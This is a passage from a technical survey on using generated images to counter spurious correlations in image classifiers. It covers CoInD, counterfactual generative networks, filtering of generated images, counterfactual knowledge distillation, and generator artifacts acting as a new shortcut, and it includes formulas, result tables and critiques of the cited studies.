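The last row covers only the missing combinations. The middle row is encouraging for rare groups because the model, when given both labels, generated nearly every combination correctly as long as training included some examples of it. But digits are much simpler than photographs, for which a handful of examples may not be enough.

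### Adding independence to the training loss

CoInD adds the independence condition to the training objective. At each step it picks two attributes $i$ and $j$ at random and compares four noise predictions for the same noisy image $x_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_i)+\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_j)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_i,c_j)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\rVert^2$$

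The first term is the usual denoising error, where $c$ is the set of labels left after blanking. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero when the prediction for the pair equals the combination of the single-label predictions. Choosing one pair per step keeps the amount of computation from growing with the number of attributes.

A small example shows how this helps with a combination that the model has never seen. Take four round clusters of points centered at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, where each coordinate stands for one attribute, and withhold the cluster at $(1,1)$. A cluster with center $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ has the score $(\mu-x)/\sigma^2$. An ordinary model that combines its single-attribute scores puts most points between the clusters at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Under the independence condition, the three known clusters determine the fourth:

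$$s_{1,1}=s_{1,-1}+s_{-1,1}-s_{-1,-1}=\frac{(1,1)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

This is the correct score for the withheld cluster. To generate the face of a blond woman, the same rule adds the scores for a blond man and a non-blond woman, then subtracts the score for a non-blond man.

On the colored digits, CoInD raised the accuracy of combined requests to 99.95% when some combinations were less common in training, and to 52.38% when they were missing. After training with unequal combinations, it also generated 4s in a wider range of colors than the ordinary model when only the digit was specified (an entropy of 2.63 bits against 1.71, where 3.32 is the maximum). This matters because a classifier trained on 4s that are always the same color would learn the correlation again.

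### Withholding one kind of face

The first CelebA test gave a much less favorable result. Gaudi and colleagues withheld smiling men from training, then tried to generate them by combining "smiling" and "male". Classifiers detected both attributes in only 8.8% of CoInD's images, compared with 10.6% for the ordinary diffusion model and 24.2% for LACE, which trains a separate model for each attribute. The paper nevertheless states that CoInD beat both on this measure. CoInD's images did look much more like real smiling men, with an FID of 43.8, compared with 95.4 for the ordinary diffusion model and 80.4 for LACE. Many of the smiles were faint, and giving "smiling" more weight made them easier to detect.

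The follow-up, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), withheld blond women instead and also trained classifiers on the generated images. This reverses the usual benchmark and leaves the 1,387 blond men as the only examples of blond hair.

An ordinary diffusion model trained on the remaining three groups produced the requested hair color and gender in 41.3% of images, and some of the blond women it generated had beards. CoInD raised the share to 85.4%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary model trained on all four groups. Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 faces of 64 by 64 pixels, split evenly among the four groups, and trained a ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair from these images alone.

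| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real, ERM | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real, GroupDRO | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Real, compositional risk minimization | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Generated by ordinary diffusion | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Generated by CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

Compositional risk minimization puts a similar constraint on the classifier instead of the generator.

The 25-point difference between the two generators is the most reliable result, because the team used the same sampling settings and classifier for both. The lead over methods that use real images is less certain, because those figures come from another paper. The follow-up reports this lead as 9 points, but that is the lead over GroupDRO; the lead over compositional risk minimization is 7.4 points. Average accuracy was also 6 points lower with CoInD's images than with images from ordinary diffusion, which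 the team attributes to a trade-off between making faithful images and enforcing independence.

CoInD requires a label for every attribute of interest, and every value of each attribute must appear somewhere in the training set. It could not generate the shelves in MetaShift's test images, and adding a new background would require retraining the model. It also assumes that each combination of attributes in the training set differs from another in only one attribute. CelebA without blond women meets this condition. Waterbirds with both minority groups removed does not, because every waterbird is then on water and every landbird on land, so the data provide no way to separate the bird from its background.

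When a combination is rare but present, reweighting the generator's training is an alternative. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, fine-tune an existing diffusion model toward a new target for each noise prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{base}}+\eta\,w\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{base}}),\qquad w=\frac{p(\text{label})}{p(\text{label}\mid\text{attribute})}$$

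The target moves the existing model's prediction $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ toward the true noise $\epsilon$, with larger corrections for combinations that the correlation makes rare, and $\eta$ sets the overall step size. In Waterbirds, $w$ would be about 15 for waterbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. The method requires at least some examples of every combination, and for waterbirds on land it would still be learning from the same 56 photographs. Its tests on real data used law-school records and online comments, not images.

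### Assembling an image from shape, texture and background

Another way to break the correlation is to generate the parts of an image separately. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, do this with class labels alone, so nobody has to label backgrounds. Three networks generate a mask $m$ with the object's shape, a foreground $f$ filled with its texture, and a background $b$. A fixed formula puts them together:

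$$x_{\text{gen}}=m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b$$

This amounts to cutting out an object and pasting it onto a scene, as in Waterbirds.

For ImageNet, all three networks start as copies of BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a given class. Each part has its own loss, and a further loss ties them together:

- **Shape.** A pretrained object detector, U2-Net, turns the network's output into a mask. The loss pushes each pixel of the mask toward 0 or 1 and penalizes masks that cover almost everything or almost nothing.
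- **Texture.** The loss compares the foreground with a grid of patches cut from the places where the mask is strongest. Over training, the object's surface spreads across the whole picture.
- **Background.** The loss penalizes anything that U2-Net still detects as an object. The object gradually shrinks and disappears, and the network fills the gap.
- **Reconstruction.** The assembled image should match the one that an unmodified BigGAN makes from the same random numbers and class label.

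During training, the shape, texture and background networks all receive the same label. Afterwards, each receives an independently drawn label, so an image can combine an ostrich shape with a strawberry texture and a diving background. With 1,000 classes, there are a billion combinations. A classifier that has to predict the shape network's label can't rely on texture or background, because neither is informative about that label.

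The losses are necessary to keep the parts separate. Without the texture loss, the mask grew to cover about 90% of the image, and without the background loss it shrank to about 10%. In both cases, one network drew nearly the whole image. The resulting images had inception scores (a measure of image quality and variety) of 198 and 196, close to BigGAN's 203. The full method scored 130, so separating the parts made the images much less realistic.

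Sauer and Geiger tested the images on three versions of the MNIST digits. In colored MNIST, color predicts the digit. Double-colored MNIST adds a background color that also predicts the digit, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colors with textures. These cues are random in the test images, so a classifier that relies only on them scores about 10%.

| Training data | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife |
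|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Real images and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Real images and counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row shows the circular problem most plainly. An ordinary GAN reproduces the link between color and digit, so its images barely help. Drawing the labels independently breaks the link and raises accuracy by 59 to 79 points. These generators used no pretrained networks, so the improvement did not come from outside data.

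The effect on ImageNet was much smaller. One test used photographs whose original backgrounds had been replaced with either a background from the same class or a random one. Adding counterfactual images to training narrowed the accuracy gap between the two from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on same-class backgrounds from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%.

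This method replaces attribute labels with the assumption that an image shows one object, with a shape and a texture, in front of a background. It also relies on U2-Net, which learned to find objects from 10,553 images. Sauer and Geiger note that the assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images. On CelebA, no mask could separate gender from the rest of the face. Small objects are also a problem, because when a bird is high in the sky, the texture network still paints large areas of sky, which would carry some of the old background into the new image.

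### Repeated training on generated images

If generators inherit correlations, training on their output might be expected to make the bias worse. Two studies found no uniform increase.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, took two datasets of captioned photographs and replaced between 20% and 100% of the images with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions. They trained an open version of CLIP on one dataset and two captioning models on the other. As the share of generated images grew, the gap between age groups in how well CLIP found the right image for a caption widened, while the gap between lighter and darker skin tones stayed about the same. About half of the CLIP comparisons showed no clear trend. The paper lists the gender gap in image search both as decreasing and as having no trend. A measure of skin-tone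 bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one captioning model, but was 2.2 at both ends of the range in the other.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photographs were already skewed, with more than twice as many images of men as of women in one validation set, so generated images with a similar skew changed little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have kept the models from learning gender or age. They warn against relying on this, since better generators may draw the faces clearly.

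In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a new generator in each of several rounds on real images mixed with earlier generated ones, then used its output to train classifiers. On digits with unevenly distributed colors, overall accuracy improved over ten rounds, but the weakest subgroups did much worse with the VGG-19 network and better with AlexNet. On small photographs grouped into 20 classes, accuracy often fell while several measures of inequality improved.

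On Hard ImageNet, all the classifiers came to rely less on spurious cues, but the generated images became much less realistic, with FID rising from 57.6 in the first round to 186.4 in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor images may reduce bias simply by adding noise, which would not be a useful way to help a rare group.

Neither study tried to add images to a rare group. Chen and colleagues made one image for each existing caption, and Zhang and colleagues aimed to approximate the training distribution. Their measures also provide little information about rare combinations. The first study compares whole demographic groups but not their intersections, and the subgroups of the small photographs are subclasses rather than combinations of a class and a spurious attribute. There is also contrary evidence from the earlier latent-space experiments, where unaltered faces from a biased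 GAN widened the gender gap.

A generator that adds no bias can still leave a rare group just as rare. If it doubled the Waterbirds training set and copied its proportions exactly, the number of waterbirds on land would rise from 56 to 112, but they would still make up 1.2% of the images, and the background would still match the bird in 95% of them.

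## Checking that generated images show what their labels say

Generated images can go wrong in different ways, so checking them requires answering four separate questions. The table applies these questions to an image of a waterbird moved from water to land.

| Question | Example of a failure | Measures that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label right? | The gull has become a songbird | Bird classifier, CLIP similarity to the class name, a person |
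| Did the attribute change? | The lake is still there | Background classifier |
| Did anything else change? | The gull has lost its bill | Pixel comparison with the original, classifiers for other attributes |
| Does the image resemble the dataset? | The picture looks like a polished advertisement | FID, CLIP similarity to real images of the group |

FID addresses only the last question. It runs both collections of images through a recognition network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

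$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. The formula contains no labels, so swapping the labels of all the generated landbirds and waterbirds would leave the overall FID unchanged. It also ignores which photograph each edited image came from. Computing FID separately for each group helps a little, because misplaced images then raise the score, but so do unusual lighting and blur. FID can even reward a wrong label. When CycleGAN erased tumors to match a collection of healthy brain scans, it made its output more like that collection.

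### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

We can't compare an edit that puts a gull in a forest with a correct answer, because nobody has a photograph of the same gull in the same pose there. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) instead tests properties that any correct counterfactual must have, based on Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It treats the editor as a function $\hat f(x,pa,pa^*)$ of an image $x$, its current attributes $pa$ and the requested attributes $pa^*$. In Waterbirds, the attributes would be the kind of bird and the background.

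For example, a four-pixel image of a waterbird on water, with two pixels for the bird and two for the water, could have brightness values (80, 90, 200, 210). The distance $d$ is the average absolute difference between pixels.

- **Composition** measures what happens when the request changes nothing:

$$d\big(x,\ \hat f(x,pa,pa)\big)$$

If the bird is already on water and we prompt the editor to put it there, an output of (80, 92, 198, 210) gives a score of (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1, while a perfect editor would score 0.

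- **Reversibility** measures what happens when the editor makes a change and then undoes it:

$$d\big(x,\ \hat f(\hat f(x,pa,pa^*),pa^*,pa)\big)$$

If moving the bird to land and back gives (80, 94, 190, 204), the score is (0 + 4 + 10 + 6)/4 = 5.

- **Effectiveness** measures whether the edited image has the requested value of attribute $k$:

$$d_k\big(\widehat{Pa}_k(\hat f_k(x,pa_k,pa_k^*)),\ pa_k^*\big)$$

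Here $\hat f_k$ changes only attribute $k$, and $\widehat{Pa}_k$ is a classifier that predicts that attribute from the image. For categorical attributes, $d_k$ is accuracy. If 100 images are edited to have land backgrounds and a background classifier detects land in 88 of them, effectiveness is 88%. A bird classifier run on the same 100 images shows how many birds kept their label.

The measures only work when used together, as Monteiro and colleagues show on handwritten digits with random colors, where the editor had to change the digit and keep the color. The VAE (variational autoencoder) in the table compresses an image into a short code, then rebuilds it from the code and the requested attributes. Color error is in percentage points of the color scale.

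| Editor | Composition | Reversibility | Correct new digit | Color error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| Ignores the original and draws a new digit | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% | 1.6 |

An editor that does nothing gets perfect scores on two of the three measures, and one that discards the photograph scores very well on the third. Repeating a request can also reveal damage that is hard to detect after a single edit. After ten requests for no change, the VAE's composition score had risen from 5.98 to 17.36, which means its output was almost as different from the original as a newly drawn digit.

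The test also detects correlations that an editor has learned. For another version of the VAE, the color error after changing the digit was 1.5 points when training colors were random and 14.2 points when each digit had its own narrow range of colors. When 1% of the training images had random colors, the error was 3.9 points, so a few exceptions were enough to prevent most of the problem, at least for digits.

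On real faces, improving one measure can worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues added or removed smiles in small CelebA photographs, varying how much of the original image's code the editor kept. Keeping all of it gave a composition score of 3.7 and an F1 score of 0.85 for the requested expression. Keeping only part raised F1 to 0.93 but worsened the composition score to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that no editor can be called the best on these measures unless it scores best on all three.

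Reversibility is a poor measure for background changes. An editor that replaces the sea completely cannot restore the same waves, while one that hides traces of them in the new image, as CycleGAN did with rooftops, scores well. Composition never tests an actual change. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also comparing edits made one at a time with the same edits made together. For example, changing a person's hair and then gender should give the same face as changing both at once. For diffusion models that exaggerate the effect of the prompt, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) calls composition ill-defined and reports only the other two measures.

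### Ranking images with CLIP

These measures grade an editor, but building a training set also requires deciding which images to keep. For images generated from scratch there is no original to compare with, so Basu and colleagues rank them with CLIP:

$$\text{score}(I)=\alpha\,\text{sim}(I,p_c)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(I,\bar z_g)$$

The first similarity compares image $I$ with the prompt $p_c$, "Photo of a" followed by the class name. The second compares it with $\bar z_g$, the average CLIP features of the group's real training images. They set $\alpha=0.5$ and keep the top 75% of each group's images.

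Suppose a generator makes four images of waterbirds on land, with these invented similarities:

| Image | Class prompt | Group average | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a forest path | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.550 | Yes |
| Songbird in a forest | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.530 | Yes |
| Duck on a lake | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.525 | Yes |
| Forest with no bird | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.425 | No |

The filter removes the worst image but keeps a songbird with the wrong label and a duck on the wrong background. A high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. The filter also always removes a quarter of the images, however many are wrong. If half of 5,000 images were wrong, the filter would keep 3,750 images, and at least 1,250 of them would be wrong even if it ranked the images perfectly.

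The background affects the score only through the group average. When 99.9% of the training images follow the spurious correlation, the rare groups have too few real images for a useful average, so Basu and colleagues set $\alpha=1$. The filter then checks whether an image shows a waterbird, but not whether the background is land. They believe this is also why images of girls that looked unlike the UTKFace photographs passed the filter.

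The table gives worst-group accuracy with Clustered DreamBooth for different ways of choosing the images.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% |
| Class prompt only | 87.0% | 83.8% | 72.7% |
| Group average only | 84.7% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Both | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

Selecting images by both similarities did best on all three datasets, beating random selection by about 3 points. But on Waterbirds, keeping every image gave the same 88.1% as filtering. Discarding a random quarter of the images should not lower accuracy by 3 points, because varying the total between 5,000 and 20,000 made little difference in another test, so some of the filter's apparent benefit is probably noise. The filter may help more when the generator has fewer real examples to learn from. When 99.9% of the real images followed the correlation, worst-group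 accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.2% with the filter and 81.8% without it.

### Pruning edits with the original classifier

DDB replaces the bird and keeps the background. It filters its edits with the ordinary ERM classifier, and each edited image must pass two tests.

The probability test asks whether the old class has become less likely. *DDB* first averages the classifier's probability for class $i$ over all the training images of that class:

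$$\Psi_i=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x\in D_i}p_i(x)$$

An image edited from class $i$ into another class passes only if its predicted probability of class $i$ is below $\Psi_i$. If training landbirds average 0.98, an edited image with a landbird probability of 0.99 fails and one with 0.90 passes. The classifier still labels the second image a landbird, so the test is lenient and mainly removes edits that changed almost nothing.

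The attribution test asks whether the repainted region provides evidence for the new class $i'$. It uses integrated gradients, which follow a straight path from the original image $x$ to the edited image $x'$ and add up how much each pixel's change raises the new class's score $f_{i'}$:

$$IG_k=(x'_k-x_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_{i'}\big(x+a(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,da,\qquad \rho=\sum_k M_k\,IG_k$$

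The mask $M$ equals 1 where the old bird was, so $\rho$ adds up the contributions from that region. The image passes if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold chosen from a sample of generated images.

Over the whole image, the contributions add up to $f_{i'}(x')-f_{i'}(x)$, the total rise in the new class's score. Since the editor repaints only the masked region, $\rho$ should be close to that total. The test is meant to catch images in which the old bird is gone but no recognizable new one has replaced it. In such images, the landbird probability may fall sharply even though the masked region contains little evidence of a waterbird.

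The table shows how many images the two tests removed and how pruning affected worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Edits removed | ERM | DDB without pruning | DDB with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 924 of 2,412 | 74.6% | 91.28% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 8,308 of 14,000 | 42.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MetaShift | 433 of 800 | 67.0% | 80.6% | 81.2% |

Pruning raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but DDB kept at least 90% of its gain over ERM without it. On MetaShift, pruning removed 299 of the 400 images altered from dog to cat, yet accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Either many of the removed images were usable, or training on many bad ones did little harm. The CelebA gain was larger, at 4.1 points, but that amounts to about seven more correct classifications among the 180 blond men in the test set.

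The Waterbirds counts are also inconsistent. For the same 93.0% accuracy, the number of removed images is 737 in the experiment on how many photographs are used to learn the token, but 924 elsewhere.

### When the filter shares the bias

DDB's filter uses the classifier that DDB is meant to correct. Suppose the editor correctly adds a gull to a forest scene. A classifier that relies on the forest may still give "landbird" a probability of 0.99, and the filter then discards the image. Gulls that the classifier already recognizes on land are more likely to pass, so the filter can remove the images that would be most useful for correcting it.

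The filter can also accept a wrong label. On CelebA, where some hair masks also covered the face, an edit meant to make a man blond might instead produce a dark-haired woman. The change of gender alone could lower the classifier's probability for "non-blond". Because the altered face lies inside the mask, the image could also pass the attribution test and be added to the training data with the label "blond".

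Using CLIP avoids dependence on the ERM classifier, but the check still depends on correlations. Most waterbirds in web photographs are near water, so CLIP may give a duck on a lake a higher similarity score for "waterbird" than a duck in a forest.

Monteiro and colleagues measured how training on biased data affects the accuracy of classifiers used to check generated images. They trained classifiers to read the digit and color from images in which the two were strongly correlated, with 1% of images breaking the pattern, then tested them on images without the correlation. Digit accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 99.2% for classifiers trained on uncorrelated images. Resampling the biased data to make digit and color independent raised digit accuracy to 96.7%, but this only works if every combination of digit and color has some examples.

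The biased judges still ranked the editors in nearly the same order. Errors that affect all the editors equally don't change their ranking, so I trust these judges more for choosing a generator than for choosing individual images, where each error removes a good image or admits a bad one.

### Correcting labels with a teacher

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier's bias to find useful images and leaves the decision about their labels to someone else. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it from a method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) For a photograph of a blond woman, it works as follows:

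1. A diffusion model alters the photograph until the classifier's prediction changes to "non-blond". If the classifier relies on gender, this may produce a blond man.
2. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the hair color really changed.
3. If it did not, the image is a "false counterfactual". CFKD adds it to the training set with its original label, "blond".
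4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process can repeat.

The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, images whose class did change, with their new label. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) discard these images because they usually belong to groups that are already large.

The teacher's decisions also provide a way to choose a model without group labels. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class changed:

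$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{N_{\text{class changed}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If a classifier relies on gender, many of its counterfactuals will change the face but not the hair, so the score will be low.

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on synthetic images of a small square, where the label was the square's brightness and the spurious attribute was the background's brightness. An "oracle" model trained without the spurious correlation worked best. A human teacher also improved the classifier, and so did a program that used a mask to check whether the changes fell on the square. A teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier to chance performance, so the benefit came from the decisions and not just from more images.

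The choice of generator also mattered. With the researchers' own method, SCE, average accuracy across the four groups rose from 55.3% to 78.7% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labeled by whether they contain cancer. None of the three alternatives improved average accuracy. SCE uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide its edits, which helps it avoid tiny pixel changes that alter the prediction without visibly changing the image.

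Delzer and Bender report worst-group accuracy for CFKD and several other methods. Most of their datasets have only 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. In the "two-sided" versions, 98% of each class follows the spurious correlation. In the "one-sided" versions, one class is balanced and 98% of the other shares one value of the spurious attribute. This attribute is a watermark's opacity in the smiling task, gender in the blond-hair task, and the hospital's color tint in Camelyon17. In the images of rat ovarian follicles, size naturally correlates with stage of growth. RR-ClArC penalizes the classifier for responding to the spurious attribute.

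| Dataset | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, one-sided | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond, two-sided | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, one-sided | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
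| Camelyon17, two-sided | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD ranked first on four of the nine datasets and had the highest average, 63.4% compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC. But on one-sided Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while GroupDRO raised it to 75.6%.

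The comparison does not test the methods under equal conditions. The other methods had correct group labels, which CFKD does not use, but CFKD had an oracle trained on balanced data. Anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly. DFR had to reuse training images that the network usually classified perfectly, which left little error to learn from, and GroupDRO started from a network that was already biased.

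The second study is not independent confirmation either, since Bender worked on both. On the five datasets the papers share, CFKD's average group accuracies are identical to the decimal, which suggests that both papers report the same runs.

Bender and colleagues showed on the squares and the watermarked faces that CFKD can also work when the minority groups are empty. Both cues are simple changes in brightness or opacity, so these results are weaker evidence that it would work for attributes such as gender.

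In practice, the teacher would usually be a person. Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so the teacher would have to make about 4,000 decisions for a dataset of 1,000 photographs. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, where anyone can see whether the square has changed. A pathologist would have to decide whether an altered tissue image still shows cancer.

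## Synthetic-image artifacts as a new shortcut

A generated image can show the right bird on the right background and still mislead a classifier, because it usually carries traces of the generator. Most generated images go into the rare groups, so these traces correlate with particular labels. A source shortcut is a classifier's reliance on where an image came from, usually together with the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, for example, a classifier could learn that land means "waterbird" in generated images and "landbird" in real ones. This rule would work during training but fail on real waterbirds in a forest.

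The concern that networks can learn details found only in synthetic images predates diffusion models. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* raised it in 2016. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) applied the idea to spurious correlations and proposed a training schedule, FFR, to avoid the problem.

### Balanced groups with unbalanced sources

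Uniform balancing adds synthetic images until every group is as large as the largest one. On Waterbirds, this means 3,498 images per group:

| Group | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3,314 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 3,442 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2,441 |

Half the images on each background now show landbirds, so the background alone no longer helps to predict the label. It does help once the classifier also knows the source:

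| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Real, land | 98% | 2% |
| Real, water | 15% | 85% |
| Synthetic, land | 0% | 100% |
| Synthetic, water | 58% | 42% |

A classifier that always chose the more common bird in each row would correctly classify 11,311 of the 13,992 training images (81%) without using the bird's appearance. Since the test images are all real, it would score 0% on both minority groups, as would a classifier that uses only the background.

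Balancing each class separately makes the shortcut stronger. It requires adding 3,314 synthetic landbirds on water and 1,001 synthetic waterbirds on land, so every synthetic image on water shows a landbird and every one on land shows a waterbird. The same rule then classifies 97% of the 9,110 training images correctly. It misses only the 240 real minority images, which the background rule also missed before synthetic images were added. If networks tend to learn solutions that leave few images to memorize, as Sagawa and colleagues argue, uniform balancing is more likely to make the network use the bird itself, because it leaves the rule with 2,681 exceptions, most of them synthetic waterbirds on water.

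Additive balancing instead adds the same number of synthetic images to every group, which is about 2,299 per group if the total stays at 9,197. The background then does not predict the bird type among the synthetic images, but the combined dataset is still biased, with landbirds in 71% of the images on land and waterbirds in 57% of those on water. A classifier that could distinguish real images from synthetic ones could therefore use the background to classify only the real ones.

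### Why adding images cannot remove the association

Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of synthetic images avoids this. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the spurious attribute and $G$ the source, real or synthetic. If $Y$ depends on $B$ in the real dataset $D$, then for every dataset $\bar D$ made by adding synthetic images to $D$,

$$P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B,G)\neq P_{\bar D}(Y)$$

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the two sides were equal for every combination of attribute and source. Then, among the real images,

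$$P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B=b,\,G=\text{real})=P_{\bar D}(Y)\quad\text{for every } b$$

The real images in $\bar D$ are exactly those in $D$, so the left side equals $P_D(Y\mid B=b)$. This probability would then be the same for every $b$, so $Y$ would not depend on $B$ in $D$, contradicting the assumption.

The latest version of the paper proves the result by comparing counts and makes the stronger assumption that the most common attribute value differs between classes. Waterbirds meets this condition, but the usual CelebA task doesn't, because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people. The shorter proof covers both cases.

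The theorem depends only on the image counts, so it holds even if synthetic images look exactly like real ones. It would also hold for 3,442 new photographs of waterbirds on land, with "old" and "new" in place of "real" and "synthetic", and those photographs would still be worth adding. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the association is or whether a classifier will use it. The bird always determines the label, so a classifier that recognizes birds doesn't need the background or the source. Whether the network learns to use the bird or the shortcut depends on how easily it can detect the source.

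The result also assumes that every real image stays in the dataset with its original weight. Discarding real majority images until the groups are equal in size would avoid this result, but would also remove most of the data.

### Generator fingerprints

Detecting the source is usually easy for a network. Digital cameras leave faint, repeated patterns in their pictures, and *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) found that GANs do too. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) describes how to estimate such a fingerprint. A denoising filter $f$ estimates the scene in each image $X_i$, and subtracting that estimate leaves a residual. Averaging the residuals of $N$ images gives

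$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(X_i-f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Averaging tends to cancel out whatever differs from image to image and leave patterns that recur at the same pixels. With $N=1{,}000$, the Fourier transform of the average showed strong peaks for every GAN tested, which means the images contained nearly periodic patterns. Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE, another text-to-image diffusion model, also produced these peaks.

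Besides fingerprints, synthetic images can also carry traces in their fine details. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) cites evidence that diffusion models do not reproduce the finest details perfectly. According to *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), detectors often have trouble with generators they were not trained on. This does little to keep a classifier from learning the artifacts as a shortcut, because the synthetic images in its training set usually all come from one generator, and it is trained on thousands of them.

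Some differences between real and synthetic images come from how the files were processed, not from the generator. If the real images are JPEG files and the synthetic ones are not, a classifier can learn to recognize compression. *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) therefore resizes both kinds in the same way and saves them in the same lossless format. This takes almost no effort and should be routine.

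An image's content can also reveal whether it is real or synthetic. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021) compared street scenes from a video game with real ones and found that trees were much more likely to appear at the top of the real pictures. A generator can introduce similar regularities. When Liang and colleagues used DecoupleGen to remove people from pictures of everyday objects, the new images showed wine glasses and apples with dining tables more often than the originals did.

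### Evidence that classifiers use the source

Qraitem and colleagues looked for the shortcut in SpuCo Animals, which has landbirds and waterbirds on land or water, and small and big dogs indoors or outdoors. Between 95% and 99.9% of the images in each class have that class's usual background. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared uniform and additive balancing with FFR, which trains on synthetic images first and then on real ones. The table gives average results over all levels of bias. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the group accuracies.

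| Method | Worst group, real | Balanced, real | Worst group, synthetic | Balanced, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform balancing | 59.5% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 82.5% |
| Additive balancing | 48.9% | 76.8% | 80.7% | 91.1% |
| FFR | 72.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 96.3% |

They conclude that the classifiers learned to be biased on both sources, because under both mixing methods the worst group scores well below the average even on synthetic images. But a classifier that ignored the source and relied on the background everywhere would show the same gap.

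If the classifier learns a source shortcut under uniform balancing, it should fail on different groups in real and synthetic images. Among real images, it should misclassify waterbirds on land. Among synthetic images, it should misclassify landbirds on land, because its training data contained few or no synthetic examples of them. The table can't confirm this because it reports worst-group accuracy without identifying the worst group.

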